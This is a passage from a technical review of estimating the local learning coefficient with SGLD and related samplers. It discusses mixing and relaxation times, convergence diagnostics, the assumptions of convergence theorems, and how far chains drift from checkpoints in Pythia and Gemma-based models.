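Shorter chains reduce the number of passes just as directly, but they are more likely to stop before the draws have spread out. In the Pythia-1B sweep, average loss was still rising during the retained draws in about 90% of the component runs examined.

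A larger step size covers the same diffusion time in fewer steps, but it adds bias and makes instability more likely. In its language-model experiments, *Patterning* instead cut ε by a factor of about three, to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and raised the number of draws by about the same factor, to 300 per chain. This roughly tripled the compute without extending the diffusion time. For a bracket-balancing task, where larger steps tended to become unstable, it used 5,000 draws at ε = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Those chains took about 17 times as many steps as the language-model chains but covered a sixth of the diffusion time.

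## Why mixing slows as networks grow

Shortening a chain is safe only if it still runs long enough for the draws to spread out, and the number of steps this takes differs enormously between directions in parameter space. In a large network, the slowest directions can require far more steps than the published chains for language models use.

### Relaxation times

On a quadratic loss, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement along a direction with total curvature a = nβμ + γ by 1 − εa/2 and adds fresh noise. The influence of the starting point therefore falls by a factor of e about every 2/(εa) steps, the relaxation time of that direction. The variance approaches its final value twice as fast and comes within 5% of it after about 3/(εa) steps.

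The sampler uses the same ε in every direction, and the steepest direction becomes unstable at ε = 4/a_max. The relaxation time of a direction is therefore at least a_max/(2a) steps for any stable ε.

With nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and a largest loss curvature of 10, a_max is about 724,000, and ε must stay below 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. In a flat direction only the tether acts, so a = 1 and the relaxation time is at least 360,000 steps. In practice ε must be smaller still, because the variance of the draws in the steepest direction grows without limit as ε approaches the stability threshold. Keeping that variance within 3% of the correct value raises the relaxation time of the flat direction to about 12 million steps.

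Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same nβ and γ in their benchmark, with chains of 50,000 steps. If a network's largest curvature is 10, a chain of that length would reach at most 24% of its final variance in a flat direction. Momentum would replace the curvature ratio with its square root, but gradient noise removes most of that gain at this inverse temperature.

Changing the target distribution helps much more. Raising γ to 100 cuts the minimum relaxation time to about 3,600 steps, and lowering nβ to 30 with γ = 1 cuts it to about 150. Both changes also alter the LLC estimate.

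### More parameters or a wider range of curvatures

Adding parameters doesn't by itself slow the chain. Suppose we sample a thousand copies of a network together, using the sum of their losses. The copies don't interact, so every direction relaxes at the same rate as in a single network, and the LLC estimate has the same relative bias after the same number of steps.

The number of parameters matters if their joint distribution must be accurate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, adds up over independent directions. With D equally slow directions, keeping the total below a fixed level takes a diffusion time that grows as log(D)/(2a). At fixed ε, going from a million such directions to a billion adds only about 3.5/(εa) steps. But discretization bias also adds up over directions, so ε must shrink as 1/√D, and the same increase in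 D then requires about thirty times as many steps. Estimating an average loss requires neither the longer diffusion time nor the smaller ε.

Larger networks can still mix more slowly, because parameters that act on the same output make the steepest direction steeper. A simple example is a product of N single weights with loss ½(w₁w₂···w_N − 1)² and a checkpoint where every weight is 1. The curvature is 1 along each individual weight, but N along the direction in which all the weights move together, because their effects on the product add up. The other N − 1 directions have zero curvature. Doubling the depth therefore halves the largest stable step size when the tether is weak, while the flat directions remain just as slow because their curvature comes only from the tether.

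The largest curvature over a set of parameters is never smaller than the largest over any subset. Sampling a whole model therefore can't allow a larger step than sampling one of its heads, at least for a quadratic loss. Ji and colleagues used a step size of ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a single head of Pythia-1B and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the full model, but they scaled these by hand, so they don't measure how curvature grows.

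A larger dataset can also slow mixing, even if the network gains no parameters. Under Watanabe's rule, going from a million examples to a billion raises nβ from 72,400 to about 48 million. With the same curvatures and γ, the minimum relaxation time of a flat direction rises by the same factor of about 670.

### Why the loss settles before the parameters

The excess loss of a quadratic is ½ Σ μ_i u_i², where μ_i is the curvature along direction i and u_i is the chain's displacement from the checkpoint in that direction. Flat directions add nothing to this sum, however far the chain moves along them, and nearly flat directions add little until the chain has had time to spread along them. The average loss can therefore level off while most of the parameters are still drifting away from the checkpoint.

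The curvature spectra that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B have no gap between steep and flat directions, so the network has directions that relax at almost every speed. The slower ones still contribute to the LLC estimate. If every direction were either steep or exactly flat, the estimate would be right as soon as the steep directions had relaxed.

Slow mixing is hard to detect from the scatter of the loss. In a quadratic loss with a negligible tether, each constrained direction adds an independent term with mean ½ and variance ½ to the scaled excess loss, nβ [ L_n(w) − L_n(w*) ]. The sum therefore has mean λ and variance λ, as in the gamma distribution described earlier. Its standard deviation is √λ, so its spread relative to the mean is 1/√λ. This is 10% when λ = 100, but only 0.17% for the 20-million-parameter deep linear network described earlier, where λ is about 366,000.

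A large network therefore gives a narrow trace and very small standard errors even if its slow directions have barely moved. Ignoring evaluation noise, ten independent draws would estimate the mean of that deep linear network's scaled loss with a standard error of about 190. If slow directions made the estimate 20% too low, it would be off by about 73,000, almost 400 times the standard error.

When the tether is strong enough to matter, the variance falls below the mean. If s_i = nβμ_i/(nβμ_i + γ), the mean is ½ Σ s_i and the variance is ½ Σ s_i². Ji and colleagues show that, in general, the mean minus the variance equals the rate at which the estimate grows with log(nβ). Where their estimates grew as the 0.6 power of nβ, the variance should therefore be only about 40% of the mean. The gap between the mean and the variance also explains why Imai's variance estimator and the usual one can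 disagree even when the draws are perfect.

### How the estimate depends on run length

Ji and colleagues give an exact formula for the average over an unfinished run. It assumes a quadratic loss, a chain that starts at the minimum, and exact gradients. Let ρ_i = 1 − εa_i/2. After s steps the variance in direction i is

ε(1 + ρ_i² + ρ_i⁴ + ··· + ρ_i^(2s−2)) = ε(1 − ρ_i^(2s)) / (1 − ρ_i²)

Averaging this over the S draws recorded before each update, and multiplying by ½nβμ_i, gives the expected estimate:

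λ̂_S = (nβε/2) Σ [ μ_i / (1 − ρ_i²) ] · [ 1 − (1 − ρ_i^(2S)) / (S(1 − ρ_i²)) ]

The first bracket gives the value after an endless run, including the discretization bias. The second bracket is the fraction of that value that a run of S steps reaches. For small steps the fraction depends only on x = εa_iS and equals 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x. The same calculation works for a program that discards the early draws:

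| εaS | Fraction reached, keeping every draw | Fraction reached, keeping the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 68% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Burn-in helps most once the run is several relaxation times long. It can't rescue a run that is much too short.

To see the effect on a whole estimate, take 600 directions: a hundred each with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. With nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the exact average over the localized posterior gives 293. A chain that keeps every draw gives:

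| Steps | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95 |
| 5,000 | 145 |
| 50,000 | 195 |
| 500,000 | 244 |
| No limit | 294 |

Each tenfold increase in length gives another hundred directions time to spread, which adds about 50. None of these values is clearly the correct one.

Discarding the first 90% of the 50,000-step run raises its estimate from 195 to about 216, which is still 26% too low. Over the last 5,000 steps, the expected scaled loss rises by only 2, which is too little to see in a trace plot because single draws have a standard deviation of 14. The rise would be easier to detect with a thousand copies of this network, because it would grow to 2,000 while the standard deviation would grow only to about 450. But the trace would still look level on a plot whose axis starts at zero.

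Stopping a chain before it equilibrates has much the same effect as strengthening the tether. If the chain covers a diffusion time t = εS and keeps every draw, each direction contributes roughly what it would at equilibrium with an extra tether of strength between 1/t and 2/t. In the 50,000-step run, t is 0.005, so the extra strength is between 200 and 400. The user set γ to only 1, so run length affects the result far more than γ does.

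The Pythia-1B spectra suggest that a real estimate could depend strongly on run length. In coordinates that scale each weight matrix by its typical entry, the quadratic estimate roughly quadrupled for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. Running a chain ten times longer would have a similar effect if the chain used those coordinates, the loss stayed quadratic and the tether was negligible.

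Cai's noise correction recovers only the fluctuation of the loss along one path of the chain. This value approaches the fluctuation under the localized posterior only if the chain mixes, the run keeps getting longer and the discretization error vanishes. Treating the posterior's value as the LLC requires further conditions on the checkpoint and the temperature.

### R-hat and effective sample size

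Statisticians usually check convergence by running several chains and computing R-hat and the effective sample size. For M chains of N draws each, let B be the variance of the chains' means and W the average variance within a chain. Then

R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + B/W )

If the chains have mixed, their means nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. A common variant splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a steady trend also raises R-hat.

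The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would determine an average equally well:

ESS = MN / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k)

Here ρ_k is the correlation between draws k steps apart, and the sum runs over all k ≥ 1. Ji and colleagues required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 in their Metropolis-corrected chains.

R-hat works best when the chains' starting points are more widely spread than the target distribution, because chains that still depend on their starting points then give different estimates. LLC chains all start at w*, so they all have zero excess loss at first and underestimate the LLC by similar amounts.

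For example, suppose 100 directions have curvature 10 and 1,000 have curvature 0.00001, again with nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. Four chains of 50,000 steps, each keeping the last 5,000 draws, would give an estimate of about 53, while the correct value is 260. Yet the split R-hat for the exact loss would be roughly 1.005 and the effective sample size about 740. Both pass the thresholds because the steep directions produce nearly all of the variation in the loss and have mixed well. The slow directions have reached less than 1% of their final variance, so they barely affect either diagnostic.

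The same four chains would fail the R-hat check badly if the program computed it for the parameters. Along a nearly flat direction, each chain still wanders like Brownian motion, so the chains drift apart even though they share a starting point. If the program keeps the whole run, B is about twice W and R-hat is about 1.7. If it keeps only the last tenth, each chain varies little around its own mean, and R-hat is about 7.5. The program could detect this without storing every parameter by recording a few fixed random combinations of them. The flat directions would dominate these combinations because the draws spread farthest there.

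Evaluating the loss on a fresh minibatch at each draw makes the usual check on the loss even less reliable. At the noise level assumed earlier, this adds a variance of about ten million to the scaled loss, while the movement of the parameters in this example adds only about 52. Successive recorded losses therefore look almost independent, and the estimated effective sample size is near 20,000, the total number of retained draws, however slowly the parameters move. Recording the loss on the same examples at every draw would remove most of this artificial independence.

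The standard remedy is to start some chains farther from the checkpoint. For a quadratic loss, chains that start too widely spread approach the answer from above, so they bracket it together with chains started at w*. But at γ = 1, starting positions that match the spread of the flat directions would move each weight by about 1. In a real network, that could destroy the predictions and put the chain near a different set of minima, where agreement or disagreement between chains would provide little information about the checkpoint.

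### The premises of the convergence theorems

These diagnostics can miss slow directions, so a theorem that guaranteed convergence would be valuable. It would have to show that the discrete steps don't diverge and that the diffusion they approximate mixes fast enough.

Many results for Langevin samplers prevent divergence by assuming a Lipschitz gradient. This means that some constant α satisfies

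‖∇log p(w₁) − ∇log p(w₂)‖ ≤ α‖w₁ − w₂‖

for every pair of parameter settings. For a smooth density, no curvature anywhere can then exceed α in magnitude, so a single small step size can suit the whole space.

Other proofs use a Lyapunov function, a function V(w) ≥ 1 that acts as a measure of distance from the centre. The drift must reduce V on average when the chain is far out, so the chain keeps returning. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the results of Teh and colleagues from 2016 and of Vollmer and colleagues also require V to have bounded second derivatives and to satisfy

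‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇log p(w)‖² ≤ C V(w)

for some constant C. Bounded second derivatives let V grow at most as the square of the distance. The gradient of log p can therefore grow at most in proportion to the distance. A more general framework from 2015, by Changyou Chen, Nan Ding and Lawrence Carin, leads to the same condition for SGLD.

Linear networks with N ≥ 2 layers violate both conditions because their loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Each entry of the product of the N weight matrices has degree N, and squaring the error doubles the degree unless the leading terms cancel. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that they cancel with probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

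Square matrices allow a shorter argument. If every layer is t times the identity matrix, the network multiplies its input by t^N. For large t, the loss grows as t^(2N) times the average squared length of the inputs, which is positive unless every input is zero. The gradient therefore grows as t^(2N−1) along this line. Both premises require the gradient to grow no faster than t, so neither can hold unless N = 1. The tether doesn't change this, since it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

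If a premise fails, the theorem doesn't tell us how the chain behaves. For finite runs, it may also be possible to get around the growth condition by altering the loss only outside a large ball, so that its gradient becomes Lipschitz. Two chains that use the same random numbers, one with the original loss and one with the altered loss, stay identical until they leave the ball. If they are very unlikely to leave during the run, a theorem about the altered loss also covers the original chain, apart from a small probability of failure. But this requires a proof that the chain is likely to stay in the ball, and the result could still allow an impractically long mixing time.

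### Guarantees near a minimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland single out one earlier local analysis, *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017). The paper studies how long SGLD takes to reach a chosen set of parameters, such as the approximate local minima. It uses a version of SGLD that rejects any step that would leave a compact region or move too far. It also assumes that the loss is bounded and smooth and that minibatch gradients rarely take extreme values.

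The bound depends on the restricted Cheeger constant. For any part A of the region outside the target set, the probability in a thin shell around A is divided by the probability of A and by the shell's thickness. The constant is the smallest such ratio. If it is large, there is no part of the region where the chain can get stuck. The number of steps to reach the target set is at most a polynomial in the dimension and the other settings, divided by the fourth power of this constant (or by 1, if the constant is larger than 1).

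A chain can reach a given set of parameters much sooner than it mixes. Zhang and colleagues note that the time to escape a basin of depth h grows exponentially in h times the inverse temperature. At an inverse temperature of nβ = 72,400, a basin only 0.001 deep gives an exponent of about 72. A chain that has to visit several such basins will effectively never mix, but for local sampling the barrier is useful because it keeps the chain near the checkpoint.

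The hitting-time bound has little bearing on local sampling, since a chain that starts at a minimum has already reached the target set. Local sampling depends on how evenly the chain then covers the neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't cover over-specified models, whose training loss can fall far below the loss on new data. Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, improved the bounds and showed that, under suitable conditions, the time to reach a point with a small gradient need not depend on the dimension. That fits the quadratic case, where adding independent parameters doesn't slow the others.

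Some recent convergence results concern training rather than sampling. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) use SGLD as a continuous-time model of SGD, with noise that depends on the parameters. They prove that it converges exponentially fast to the minimizer of the training loss for networks whose behaviour stays close to that of a linearized model. A sampler that converged to the minimizer would have failed, because its draws should stay spread out.

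Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, allow the minima to form a connected curved surface instead of a single point, which is closer to what local sampling needs. They show that at low temperature, the mixing time of the Langevin diffusion is at most proportional to the inverse temperature, up to logarithmic factors. Converted to the time scale used here, the diffusion time depends on the shape of the surface and doesn't grow with nβ, apart from those factors. For a circle of minima with radius R, it is of order R². The number of steps still grows with nβ, because the steep directions across the surface force ε to shrink. The same holds in the quadratic case, with the tether radius in place of R.

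The theorem assumes that, near the minima, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. It also assumes that there are no saddle points and that all the minima lie in a bounded region. The loss u²v² violates the gradient condition near the origin, where the ratio of squared gradient to loss, 4(u² + v²), falls to zero. Even the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a saddle point at the origin and minima that extend to infinity. The theorem's setting also doesn't include a separate tether whose strength stays fixed as the temperature falls. Gong and colleagues say their method could handle one region of a landscape with several basins, given suitable boundary conditions, but they don't carry out this extension.

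*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) treats much more general degenerate minima. As nβ grows, the chain moves quickly across the set of minima and slowly along it. Larsson derives a candidate for the slow motion, in which the chain drifts towards more degenerate points, meaning those with a lower LLC, or with the same LLC and a higher multiplicity.

The loss u⁴v² is an example of how this could affect an estimate. Its minima form two crossing lines. The LLC is ½ on the line v = 0, away from the crossing, and ¼ on the line u = 0. Suppose a chain starts at u = 1, v = 0, with nβ = 72,400, ε = 10⁻⁷ and no tether. The fast motion in v settles after about 200 steps, and the average loss then gives the correct estimate of ½ for the checkpoint. Meanwhile u drifts towards the crossing, which it reaches after about ten million steps on average in the limiting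 process. The chain then stays near the line u = 0, and the estimate drops to ¼.

A tether with γ = 1 would not prevent this, because the drift towards the crossing is stronger than the tether's pull everywhere between the checkpoint and the crossing. The later value is close to the correct average over the localized posterior, which puts most of its probability near the more degenerate line, but it is the wrong LLC for the checkpoint. A longer run can therefore sample its intended distribution better and still give a worse estimate of the LLC at w*.

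Larsson's results cover continuous time, exact gradients and analytic losses, so they exclude ReLU networks. They also cover a quadratic penalty like the tether. Larsson has not proved that the chain's paths converge to the candidate motion, or that the motions on different parts of the set of minima join into a single process. The analysis also does not establish how many steps a discrete chain with minibatches needs to be reliable.

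## How far chains travel in billion-parameter language models

A chain that is too short to mix can still move the network far from its checkpoint. Noise moves every weight at every step, while the loss and the tether to the checkpoint may need thousands of steps to limit that movement. In language models with billions of parameters, the noise accumulated over a few hundred steps can be larger than the weights.

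### The settings in use

Urdshals and colleagues ran RMSProp-SGLD on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran it on a nine-billion-parameter reward model built from Google's Gemma 2. Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD on Pythia-1B, usually one component at a time.

| Model | Sampler | ε | nβ | γ | Chains × steps | Minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, one head | SGLD | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.77 | 0.012 | 2 × 160 | 8 |
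| Pythia-1B, all parameters | SGLD | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 | 0.1 | 2 × 210 | 8 |
| Pythia-1B, all parameters | RMSProp-SGLD | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 300 | 4 × 100 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B, all parameters | RMSProp-SGLD | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 4 × 100 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 reward model, 9B | RMSProp-SGLD | 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 50,000 | 4 × 3,000 | 16 |

*Structural Inference* used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for a small language model, with plain SGLD and ε = 0.001. Urdshals and colleagues kept the same γ and nβ for the whole Pythia family but lowered ε from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. They also halved the chain length to 100 steps for models with a billion parameters or more. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

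Neither paper that used RMSProp-SGLD lists R-hat or an effective sample size alongside its settings. Urdshals and colleagues check their estimates against how well the models compress, and Wang and colleagues check theirs by retraining the model. Ji and colleagues check the chains directly by measuring how far the weights moved and whether the loss had levelled off.

### Noise compared with the size of a weight

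After T steps of SGLD, noise alone has moved each weight a typical distance of √(εT). For one head of Pythia-1B, this distance is 0.063 after 160 steps at ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, while Ji and colleagues' figures imply that the weights have a root mean square of about 0.024. They calculated that the median ratio of noise displacement to typical weight size is 2.59 across all components and checkpoints. At that ratio, the trained values account for about 13% of the mean square of the displaced weights.

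The tether does almost nothing to prevent this. With γ = 1, it allows each weight to spread by 1, about 40 times the weight's typical size. With γ = 0.012, the value used for a head, it allows a spread of 9. Over 160 steps, the tether's pull removes about 0.002% of a displacement.

A γ of 300 allows a spread of 0.058, which is 2.4 times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Urdshals and colleagues' chains would cover most of that distance. If RMSProp's scaling factors are near 1, the weights end up about 0.044 from the checkpoint, and larger factors bring them closer to 0.058.

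In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the smaller ε leaves the chain much less time to spread. With scaling factors near 1, the chain's variance along a flat direction reaches only 9% of its final value, and factors of 10 would raise this to 59%. In the 14-million-parameter model, 200 steps at ε = 10⁻³ are enough to reach practically all of the final variance. By the rule for unfinished runs in the previous section, and again with factors near 1, stopping early acts like an extra tether of strength 5 to 10 in the smallest model and 3,300 to 6,700 in the largest. The nominal γ is 300 in both, so differences between their LLC estimates partly reflect how far each chain travelled.

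The reward-model chains are held much closer to the checkpoint. A γ of 50,000 allows a spread of 0.0045, about a fifth of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, though Gemma's weights may be larger or smaller. Wang and colleagues set the stability constant δ to 0.1. A typical entry of the minibatch gradient would exceed δ only if the norm of the whole gradient were above about 9,500, so the scaling factors should settle near 10 and the sampler should behave like plain SGLD with a step size of 10⁻⁶.

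The chain's early steps are very short because the running average of squared gradients starts at 1 and the program also divides it by 1 − b^(t+1), a correction designed for an average that starts at 0. In a flat direction, the chain needs about 340 of its 3,000 steps to come within 5% of its final variance. After that, its relaxation time is about 40 steps, so this chain explores the range its tether allows.

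The drawback is that the loss has little influence on the draws. It constrains them more than the tether does only in directions where its curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). This threshold is 167 for the reward model and 10 with Urdshals and colleagues' settings.

### Displacements measured in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues directly measured how far chains moved for five components and for the whole model, at four checkpoints from initialization to the end of training. They ran two chains in each of the 24 conditions. With the settings of their main sweep, the median displacement was 4.76 times the typical weight. This is higher than the 2.59 they calculated for the full set of components and checkpoints, because the weights in these 24 conditions, a quarter of which used the untrained network, tend to be smaller.

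They then repeated the runs without the loss gradient, using the same random numbers for the noise. In the fully trained model, the average loss on closing brackets was 1.38 at the checkpoint. It averaged 10.56 along an SGLD chain that moved all the parameters, and 11.59 along the matching chain without the gradient. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83. The SGLD chain was therefore sampling networks that had lost nearly all their ability to predict closing brackets.

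The gradient still made a difference, although its contribution to each step was typically 100,000 times smaller than the noise. The noise is spread over up to a billion directions, and only about 1/32,000 of its length lies along any one of them. Successive gradients point partly in the same direction, so their small contributions add up.

Larger values of γ and nβ did not keep the chains close either. Ji and colleagues reran the 24 conditions with γ = 100 and with nβ = 636 (Watanabe's value for the 5,475 bracket positions in their data) and nβ = 1,700. They counted a chain as local if it ended in a region where the model's predictions are nearly unchanged. In this region, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical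 weight.

| γ | nβ | ε | Median displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending inside the region | Loss when sampling the whole trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.1 | 1.77 | sweep settings | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 100 | 636 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 636 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
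| 10⁶ | – | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Raising nβ from 636 to 1,700 did not change the displacement, because noise determines it. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the loss fell below the checkpoint's 1.38 even though the noise had moved the weights by more than their own size. The gradient was in effect fine-tuning the model on the bracket strings while the noise randomly perturbed its weights. A low loss trace therefore does not show that a chain has stayed near its checkpoint.

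The fine-tuning also made the LLC estimates negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the median estimates were −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. This is the problem described earlier for checkpoints that are not minima. Pythia-1B's parameters do not minimize the loss on synthetic brackets because the model was trained to predict general text.

### Chains that were still climbing

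The main sweep's loss traces also show that its chains had not settled. Ji and colleagues examined 20,654 combinations of component and checkpoint, and in 90.5% of them the average loss was higher in the second half of the 60 retained draws than in the first half.

The estimate therefore depends on which steps the program averages. The published sweep averages all 160 steps for each component. Averaging only the last 60 raised estimates above 0.1 by a median factor of 1.89. But the ranking of the 144 components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions.

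The factor of 1.89 suggests that the loss rose more steeply than a quadratic as the chain moved outward. If the loss were quadratic and no direction had begun to level off, the excess loss would grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the ratio would be 1.63. Directions that had levelled off would lower the ratio.

In a separate measurement, Ji and colleagues estimated the second-order and fourth-order parts of the loss near each checkpoint. After they adjusted for the model's loss, weight size and training step, a component's SGLD estimate was almost uncorrelated with its summed curvature over training (−0.07). When they also adjusted for curvature, the estimate correlated with the fourth-order part (0.50). The quadratic formulas used to interpret LLC estimates therefore describe these chains poorly.

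### The tether dilemma

Ji and colleagues conclude that no choice of γ makes SGLD a local sampler at this scale. Their argument has four steps:

1. An LLC estimate describes the neighbourhood of a checkpoint only if the draws stay where the model's predictions are nearly unchanged.
2. Noise pushes every weight outward, and in the many directions where the loss is nearly flat, only the tether holds the draws back.
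3. Keeping the displacement to 0.05 of a typical weight requires γ of about 700,000.
4. With a tether that strong, the loss has a negligible effect, and the draws come from the Gaussian prior alone.

A loose tether lets the chain leave the region, and a tight one makes the draws reproduce only the prior. They therefore recommend restricting the draws to the region directly.

The third step sets a strict target. When Ji and colleagues moved a component's weights by random amounts averaging 0.1 of a typical weight (γ of about 175,000), all 256 random displacements stayed inside the region for 88.5% of the component–checkpoint pairs. At 0.2 (γ of about 44,000), they all stayed inside for 52% of pairs. These tests moved one component at a time, and displacements of the whole model would have to be smaller to stay inside the region.

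The fourth step depends on nβ, because raising nβ in proportion to γ preserves the influence of the loss. At γ = 700,000 and nβ = 1.77, the loss outweighs the tether only where the curvature exceeds 400,000. Raising nβ to 70 million lowers that threshold to 0.01. This nβ is still far below the value of about 11 billion that Watanabe's rule gives for the 300 billion tokens on which Pythia-1B trained.

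Minibatches make such a high inverse temperature impractical. In the well-specified case, gradient noise biases the draws nβ/m times as much as discretization does, or 140,000 times as much with minibatches of 500. With 1,000 draws and the noise level assumed earlier, evaluation noise would give the LLC estimate a standard error of about 100,000. The checkpoint would also have to be a minimum of the loss being sampled, or the stronger loss term would pull the chain away from it.

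The argument therefore holds for minibatch SGLD at the temperatures people use, but the localized posterior itself may still be useful for a billion-parameter model. Exact gradients on a fixed dataset remove the minibatch noise, and Ji and colleagues make the checkpoint an exact minimum by replacing the usual loss with the divergence of the model's predictions from the checkpoint's.

### Whether rankings and trends are enough

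As in the benchmark on deep linear networks, estimates that are all wrong by a similar factor could still rank components correctly or reveal changes during training.

The correlation of 0.994 is between rankings from two averages over the same chains, and both averages include the last 60 steps. It shows that the choice of averaging window hardly matters for ranking components, but not that longer chains or a different tether would give the same ranking.

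Changing the tether did affect the results when Ji and colleagues used a more accurate sampler. They compared the sampler's LLC estimates with the effect of switching each component off. The rank correlation was 0.64 when the tether scaled with the typical weight in each matrix, and 0.86 when it allowed every weight the same absolute spread. The two tethers also differed in overall strength. By contrast, doubling or halving the radius or the inverse temperature barely changed the ranking of a smaller set of components.

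Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC estimates with a measure of compressibility that does not rely on the chains. For each Pythia checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of at least 0.98. This fits their theory, which predicts that more complex models are harder to compress.

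The fit is less decisive than its R² suggests. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of it, and in most of the models the estimated LLC rises smoothly throughout training. Plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, so another quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted well too. Urdshals and colleagues list the sensitivity of LLC estimates to sampler settings, and the likely gap between estimated and true values, as the main limitations of their work.

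A smooth trend can even be an upside-down copy of the training curve. If the noise raises the loss to roughly the same level at every checkpoint, subtracting the checkpoint's own loss produces this copy. Something close to this happened when Ji and colleagues sampled all the parameters of Pythia-1B. Across the 154 checkpoints, the estimates correlated at 0.989 and 0.991 with the negative of the model's loss on the two versions of the bracket task. A constant sampled loss explained 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates, though much less after step 2,000.

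Ji and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover, from the model's internal activity, the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The SGLD estimates for single components tended to rise as this readout improved during training. The median correlation was still 0.46 after they controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. None of their local measurements tracked the readout in this way. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the estimates follow the long trend and are little help in finding when a change occurred.

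The reward-model study is the strongest evidence of practical usefulness. After Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data, accuracy on the benchmark questions where style cues favour the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training runs. Reweighting by response length alone did far worse, so the measurements contained useful information about individual training examples.

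But that success doesn't require accurate posterior samples. If the tether fully determines the draws, the covariance of two losses is, to first order, the dot product of their gradients at the checkpoint divided by γ. That dot product already indicates whether training on one example helps with another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between their samples and the localized posterior is "not under good theoretical control". Repeating the measurement without the loss gradient would show how much the posterior adds. In the similar test on Pythia-14M described earlier, samples from a plain Gaussian preserved some of the structure but yielded far fewer clusters.

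The evidence therefore gives some support to comparisons between components at fixed settings, but not to the numerical value of an estimate or to comparisons between models whose chains covered different diffusion times.

### Samplers that stay near the checkpoint

Ji and colleagues tried several ways to sample the neighbourhood of a Pythia-1B checkpoint without SGLD. All of them evaluate a fixed set of 128 bracket strings in full. Here r is now the tether radius in units of a typical weight, and nβr² takes the place of nβ/γ.

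The simplest method, importance weighting, doesn't need a chain. The program draws 128 random displacements from the Gaussian prior and uses both each displacement and its negative. It discards any that leave the region and weights the rest by exp(−nβK), where K is the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. The method has no step size or burn-in, and the same draws can be reused at every temperature.

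Importance weighting is unreliable when a few draws receive nearly all the weight. If nβK is roughly normal across the draws with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is about exp(−s²) times the number of draws, which is 37% of them at s = 1 and 2% at s = 2. Only 55% of the settings passed Ji and colleagues' checks. The method was reliable only in those settings, where the loss had moved the posterior so little from the prior that the estimate was nearly proportional to the summed curvature.

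The second method is a Markov chain with prior-preserving proposals, known as preconditioned Crank–Nicolson. From displacement u it proposes

u′ = √(1 − a²) u + a r ξ

where ξ is a vector of standard normal numbers. If u follows the Gaussian prior, so does u′, whatever the number of dimensions. The Metropolis test then needs only the change in K, and it accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(−nβ[K(u′) − K(u)])). Ji and colleagues used a = 0.9, so each proposal kept 44% of the previous displacement. They started the four chains at independent draws from the prior instead of at the checkpoint, which makes R-hat more informative.

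All 288 of these runs, which covered every component on synthetic and natural text, passed the convergence checks, and the chains sampled their intended distribution accurately. But r was 0.1 and nβ was 1,000, so nβr² was only 10. At that setting the estimates did not measure the number of constrained directions. They ranked the components almost exactly as summed curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997 on the synthetic brackets.

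To reach higher inverse temperatures, Ji and colleagues added exact gradients to the proposals, which gives a form of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. They sampled seven components at six checkpoints, with three radii and five values of nβ from 100 to a million. They sampled both the real loss and its quadratic approximation in each of the 630 settings.

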